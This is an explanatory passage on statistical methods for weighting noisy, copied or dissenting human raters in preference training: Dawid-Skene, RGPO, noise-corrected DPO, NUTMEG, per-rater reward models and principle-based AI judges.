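The weights in step 3 come from Bayes' rule. If A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand and raters err independently, a vote for A from a rater of accuracy p multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

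log-odds that A is right = sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over A's voters − the same sum over B's voters

| Rater's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 |

Five raters with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.03, so one rater with 90% accuracy narrowly outvotes them. If all five disagree with her, she has a 54% chance of being right. A rater who is right only 20% of the time is more useful than one who is right 60% of the time, because her vote for A is good evidence for B. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) cites a 1982 proof that no other rule makes fewer mistakes if the developer knows the accuracies and the errors are independent.

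Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time. A majority vote gets 79% of the items right, which is worse than the best rater does alone. Over many items, she matches the majority 79% of the time and the others match it 70% of the time. Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which they call "slow but sure", starts from these agreement rates, so it already ranks her first. After five rounds, its estimates are 79% for her and 63% for the others, and they keep moving slowly towards the true figures.

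Dawid and Skene's method has the largest advantage over majority voting when most raters are useless. If 10 of 100 raters are always right and the other 90 click at random, the majority is wrong about 15% of the time. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) proves that in a large enough crowd of this kind, majority voting can become no more accurate than a coin flip while Dawid and Skene's method still identifies the experts. The method can identify them because they agree with one another more often than they would by chance.

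### Copied answers, narrow experts and short records

Raters who copy one another also agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose three of five raters secretly use the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, and the other two work carefully and are right 90% of the time. The chatbot's answer wins every majority vote. The procedure therefore scores the three chatbot users as 100% accurate and the careful raters as 66% accurate, and from then on it always accepts the chatbot's answer. Gao and Zhou cap the accuracy estimates because one that reaches 0% or 100% gets stuck there, but a cap wouldn't help here, since the three copied votes would still win. Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption behind the weights.

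Raters who are good at different things cause another problem. Gao and Zhou consider a crowd in which half the raters are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on the other, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose the two types are coding and medicine, and only 1% of the items are medical. The coders then have an overall accuracy of 79.7% and the medics 50.3%, so a coder's guess about a drug gets more than 100 times the weight of a medic's informed answer. Majority voting does better here, because the coders' guesses tend to cancel out. Estimating accuracy separately for each topic would help if the developer knew the topics in advance. Gao and Zhou say it is an open question whether a method that also has to infer each rater's specialty comes with any guarantee.

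A short record can also mislead, since a rater who has matched the guesses on all three of her items gets an infinite weight. For such cases Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme weight, p − 1/2, which gives the 90% rater only four times the influence of a 60% rater. It also makes less use of a single outstanding expert.

All of this requires several people to rate the same item. HH-RLHF, with one rater per prompt, offers nothing to compare.

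### Reliability weights in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, brought the procedure into preference training under the name Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Each rater can prefer either answer or call a tie. In place of a single accuracy, the method estimates a three-by-three table for each rater, showing how often she gives each verdict when the true verdict is A, B or a tie. This can reveal, for example, a rater who calls ties to avoid committing herself. The method then discards the comparisons it judges to be ties and trains on the rest, with more weight on those where reliable raters agree:

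weight = (tanh(1 − H) + 1) / 2

H measures how split the raters are, after adjusting for reliability, and ranges from 0 when they are unanimous to 1 when they are evenly divided. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. The difference is modest because even an even split would get 0.5.

The ratings came from real people in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified raters. The other dataset, a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps individual ratings, has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify the raters. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each of the six positions in HelpSteer2's lists of ratings as one person. They argue that the positions differ systematically, but if a position contains several people's ratings, its reliability is not that of any one person.

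They added RGPO to DPO and two related training methods, SimPO and IPO, and tested each on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The baselines weighted all raters equally. Two automatic benchmarks compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. With DPO and the MultiPref dataset, RGPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% on one benchmark, and from 35.6% to 38.3% on the other after a correction for answer length. Across all the combinations, 32 of 36 scores rose and four fell, and 15 of the rises were statistically significant.

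RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. Training the Llama model on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut its uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO the rate was 25.6%, still below the starting rate.

Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating reliability. When Huang and colleagues used the agreement weights without those estimates, the score fell from 43.7% to 42.5%. But dropping the comparisons raters felt least confident about raised it from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. Although RGPO keeps every rater, it discards much of what they disagreed about. It drops comparisons it classes as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2, up from 12% of each under equal voting.

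### Inferring which users pay attention

Users who click on their preferred answer rarely share a prompt, so nobody can compare their votes. *Users as Annotators* gets round this by taking the two answers from two different models, one better than the other. An attentive user should prefer the better model's answers more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick each model half the time. The paper writes this as

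chance of choosing the better model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often careful people prefer the better model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the better model 74% of the time and one with η = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. A procedure much like Dawid and Skene's estimates each user's η from her clicks. It needs a value for μ, which the developer can get by having experts label a few tens of examples.

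These users were simulated, with 400 in the main experiments making 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices and a coin flip supplied the careless ones. The method then removed the least attentive fifth of users instead of giving them less weight. After DPO on all the data, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version 58% to 67% of the time, depending on the setting. Filtering raised this to 64% to 73%, with gains of one to six percentage points across settings.

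The filter had no effect when both answers came from the same model, because μ is then 0.5 and attentive users look just like careless ones. Even then, knowing each user's true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

The simulation gave every attentive user the same taste, because one reward model made all their choices. Real users may have good reasons to prefer the weaker model, such as its shorter answers. If a careful user picks it 60% of the time, the method will estimate her attentiveness at about zero. The paper suggests grouping users or taking their prompts into account when their preferences differ, but a developer would have to test this on real people to see whether it separates taste from carelessness.

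### Training that expects wrong labels

Some methods don't estimate anything about individual raters. They assume that a fixed share ε of all labels has been flipped at random and adjust the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. If 90% of careful raters prefer A and a tenth of the labels are flipped, A's recorded share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A developer who knows ε can work backwards:

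true share = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds this correction into DPO. Its loss subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels, but the estimate is noisier. At ε = 0.1 the loss multiplies the two terms by about 1.1 and 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 it multiplies them by 3 and 2, so small random variations in the data have large effects. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and the formula divides by zero.

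An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives it from the same assumption about random flips. It stops a model from becoming too sure of any one label, but it doesn't recover the clean preferences. The two methods can push a model in opposite directions. Here is what each would learn from a 70% to 30% split if the developer assumed that 20% of labels were flipped:

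| Method | Share for A that the model learns | Odds for A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70% | about 4,800 to 1 |
| Conservative DPO | 62% | about 130 to 1 |
| Corrected DPO | 83% | about 10 million to 1 |

The method depends on ε, the assumed rate of flipped labels, which the developer has to supply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real data. If random flips caused all of the 37% disagreement in HH-RLHF, ε would be about 0.25, since two raters who each randomly flip a quarter of their labels disagree about that often. If some of the disagreement is honest, the right value is lower, but the data doesn't show by how much.

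A single flip rate is also unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on some items than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip rate ε vary by item and gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the model gave a label only a 10% chance, and ε for that item is 0.2. Ordinary DPO would correct the model with a strength of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new method would use about 0.2. The smaller correction is sensible if the label is a slip, but it also weakens the influence of a rater with an uncommon view, even if she was hired to provide that view.

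A saboteur chooses which labels to flip, so a model of random flips describes sabotage poorly. Corruption-robust methods assume only that at most a share ε of the data is bad, and they allow that share to be as harmful as possible. They can guarantee only a limit on the damage. If A has 70% of the votes and up to 5% of the votes are corrupt, between 68.4% and 73.7% of honest raters prefer A, so corrupt votes can't account for A's lead. If A has 52%, the honest share lies between 49.5% and 54.7%, so it is unclear which answer most honest raters prefer. Collecting more votes doesn't narrow these ranges if the corrupt share stays the same. A limit on the overall corrupt share also doesn't protect rare subjects, where one attacker may supply every rating.

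### When 30% of raters see it differently

Dawid and Skene's procedure, RGPO and the corrected losses all assume that each comparison has one true answer. Huang and colleagues say their "latent preference" is only a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but their calculation still scores each rater by how well she matches that summary.

Suppose 100 careful raters judge every item, and each answers according to her own view 90% of the time and makes a mistake the other 10%. Thirty of them share a view that differs from the majority's on some questions, such as how to comfort someone who is grieving. On all other questions, the 100 raters hold the same view. The procedure treats the majority's answer as the truth, so it scores the 70 raters in the majority as 90% accurate. The other 30 score lower as the share of disputed items rises.

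| Disputed items | Estimated accuracy of the 30 | Weight of each | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 30% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 17% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | Their votes count for the other side |

In the last row, the procedure treats the 30 as reliably wrong, so it counts their votes for B as evidence for A.

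Majority voting would also record A as the winner of each disputed item, but dissenting wouldn't reduce a rater's influence on other items. Dawid and Skene's weights apply to every item, including questions of fact on which the 30 are as accurate as everyone else. When 40% of the items are disputed, a careful member of the minority has a weight of 0.32, while a member of the majority who clicks at random on half her items scores 70% and has a weight of 0.85.

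The corrected loss also treats minority preferences as errors, though it doesn't estimate each rater's reliability. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 30%, a 70% preference for A is corrected to (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4, or 100%, which removes the minority's preference.

*NUTMEG* studied the problem with simulated raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority. Dawid and Skene's method and four alternatives, including majority voting, recovered the majority's views accurately but got the minority's views wrong more often as the share of disputed items grew.

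None of this matters when the comparison has one right answer. If 30% of raters share a false belief about a drug dose, it is right to treat their votes as errors. The statistics look the same whether or not a question has a true answer, so the developer has to decide which questions do before choosing the method.

### Weighting raters without penalizing dissent

One remedy is to score raters against their own group, as NUTMEG does. In simulations, its estimates of raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one answer for everybody. This takes a lot of data when a group is small. Five ratings per item were enough to recover the minority's views with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%.

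On real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on the raw labels did, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers suspect that opinions about offensiveness didn't follow demographic lines in that dataset. The method's main weakness is that it still treats anyone who disagrees with their own group as unreliable. Such disagreement was common among conservatives in Ali and colleagues' data.

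A developer can model each rater separately instead of grouping them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) does this for tasks such as detecting hate speech, with a model that predicts each rater's label rather than a single label for everyone. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) also models differences between individual raters. In RLHF, the equivalent would be a reward model for each rater. These models would probably be built on shared features, because most people supply too few ratings to train one from scratch.

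Training a separate reward model for each rater reduces the influence of random clicking almost automatically. If a rater picks each answer half the time, her model learns a reward gap near zero between them, so she has little effect on the average of everyone's rewards. A consistent dissenter's model learns as large a gap as anyone else's, but so do the models of a saboteur and a rater who always picks the longer answer. The developer also needs a rule for combining the models. *Dealing with Disagreements* warns that weighting them by agreement with the majority could marginalize minorities even more than majority voting does. It also warns that modeling one person's opinions on sensitive subjects puts that person's privacy at risk.

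Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models of this kind could absorb many inconsistencies, and that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be defensible. They object that adding parameters doesn't distinguish a rater with no opinion from a rater swayed by the wording. Both can produce the same variation, but only the second rater's answers contain anything to learn.

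A developer can also weight raters by their self-consistency, which Liu, Wang and colleagues propose as a way to monitor raters. If a rater makes her usual choice with probability q, she will choose the same answer both times she sees a comparison with probability q² + (1 − q)². The developer can solve this for q and use ln(q/(1 − q)) as the rater's weight. In the example with 100 raters, members of both camps repeat 82% of their choices, which gives everyone a q of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20. Someone who clicks at random repeats half of her choices and gets a weight of zero.

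Like any check based on repeated items, these weights don't detect chatbot use or fixed habits. They are also imprecise when there are few repeats. With only 20, the measured rate for a rater whose true rate is 82% would typically be off by about nine percentage points, and her weight could easily fall anywhere from 1.7 to 3.0. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model.

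### Replacing raters with written principles

Instead of weighting human ratings, a developer can have an AI model compare the answers according to written principles, as in Constitutional AI. The AI judge doesn't get tired or rush to earn more per hour, and a saboteur can't hide among contractors. Written principles can also call for a response that isn't among the answers being compared, while a vote can only pick one of them. For example, when someone is grieving, a principle can require the model to find out what the person believes before offering a religious or secular reply.

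Reliability weighting doesn't help when a single judge gives all the ratings, and collecting more ratings from that judge doesn't cancel out its errors. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and models from different companies often give the same advice.

Training then depends on the judgment of the people who write the principles. They could be the company's staff, outside experts or a sample of the public, and choosing among them raises the same problems as choosing raters. Asking the public doesn't guarantee real opinions either. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to the principles behind Constitutional AI, since people can endorse a rule about "respect" or "balance" without a settled view of what it requires. Where a principle is vague, the judge model interprets it using whatever it learned in training.

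Someone who writes the principles also has more power than a single rater. One rater among 300 can barely move a 70% majority, but a slanted sentence in the principles can affect every comparison it applies to. If the company publishes the principles, outsiders can at least find that sentence and object to it.
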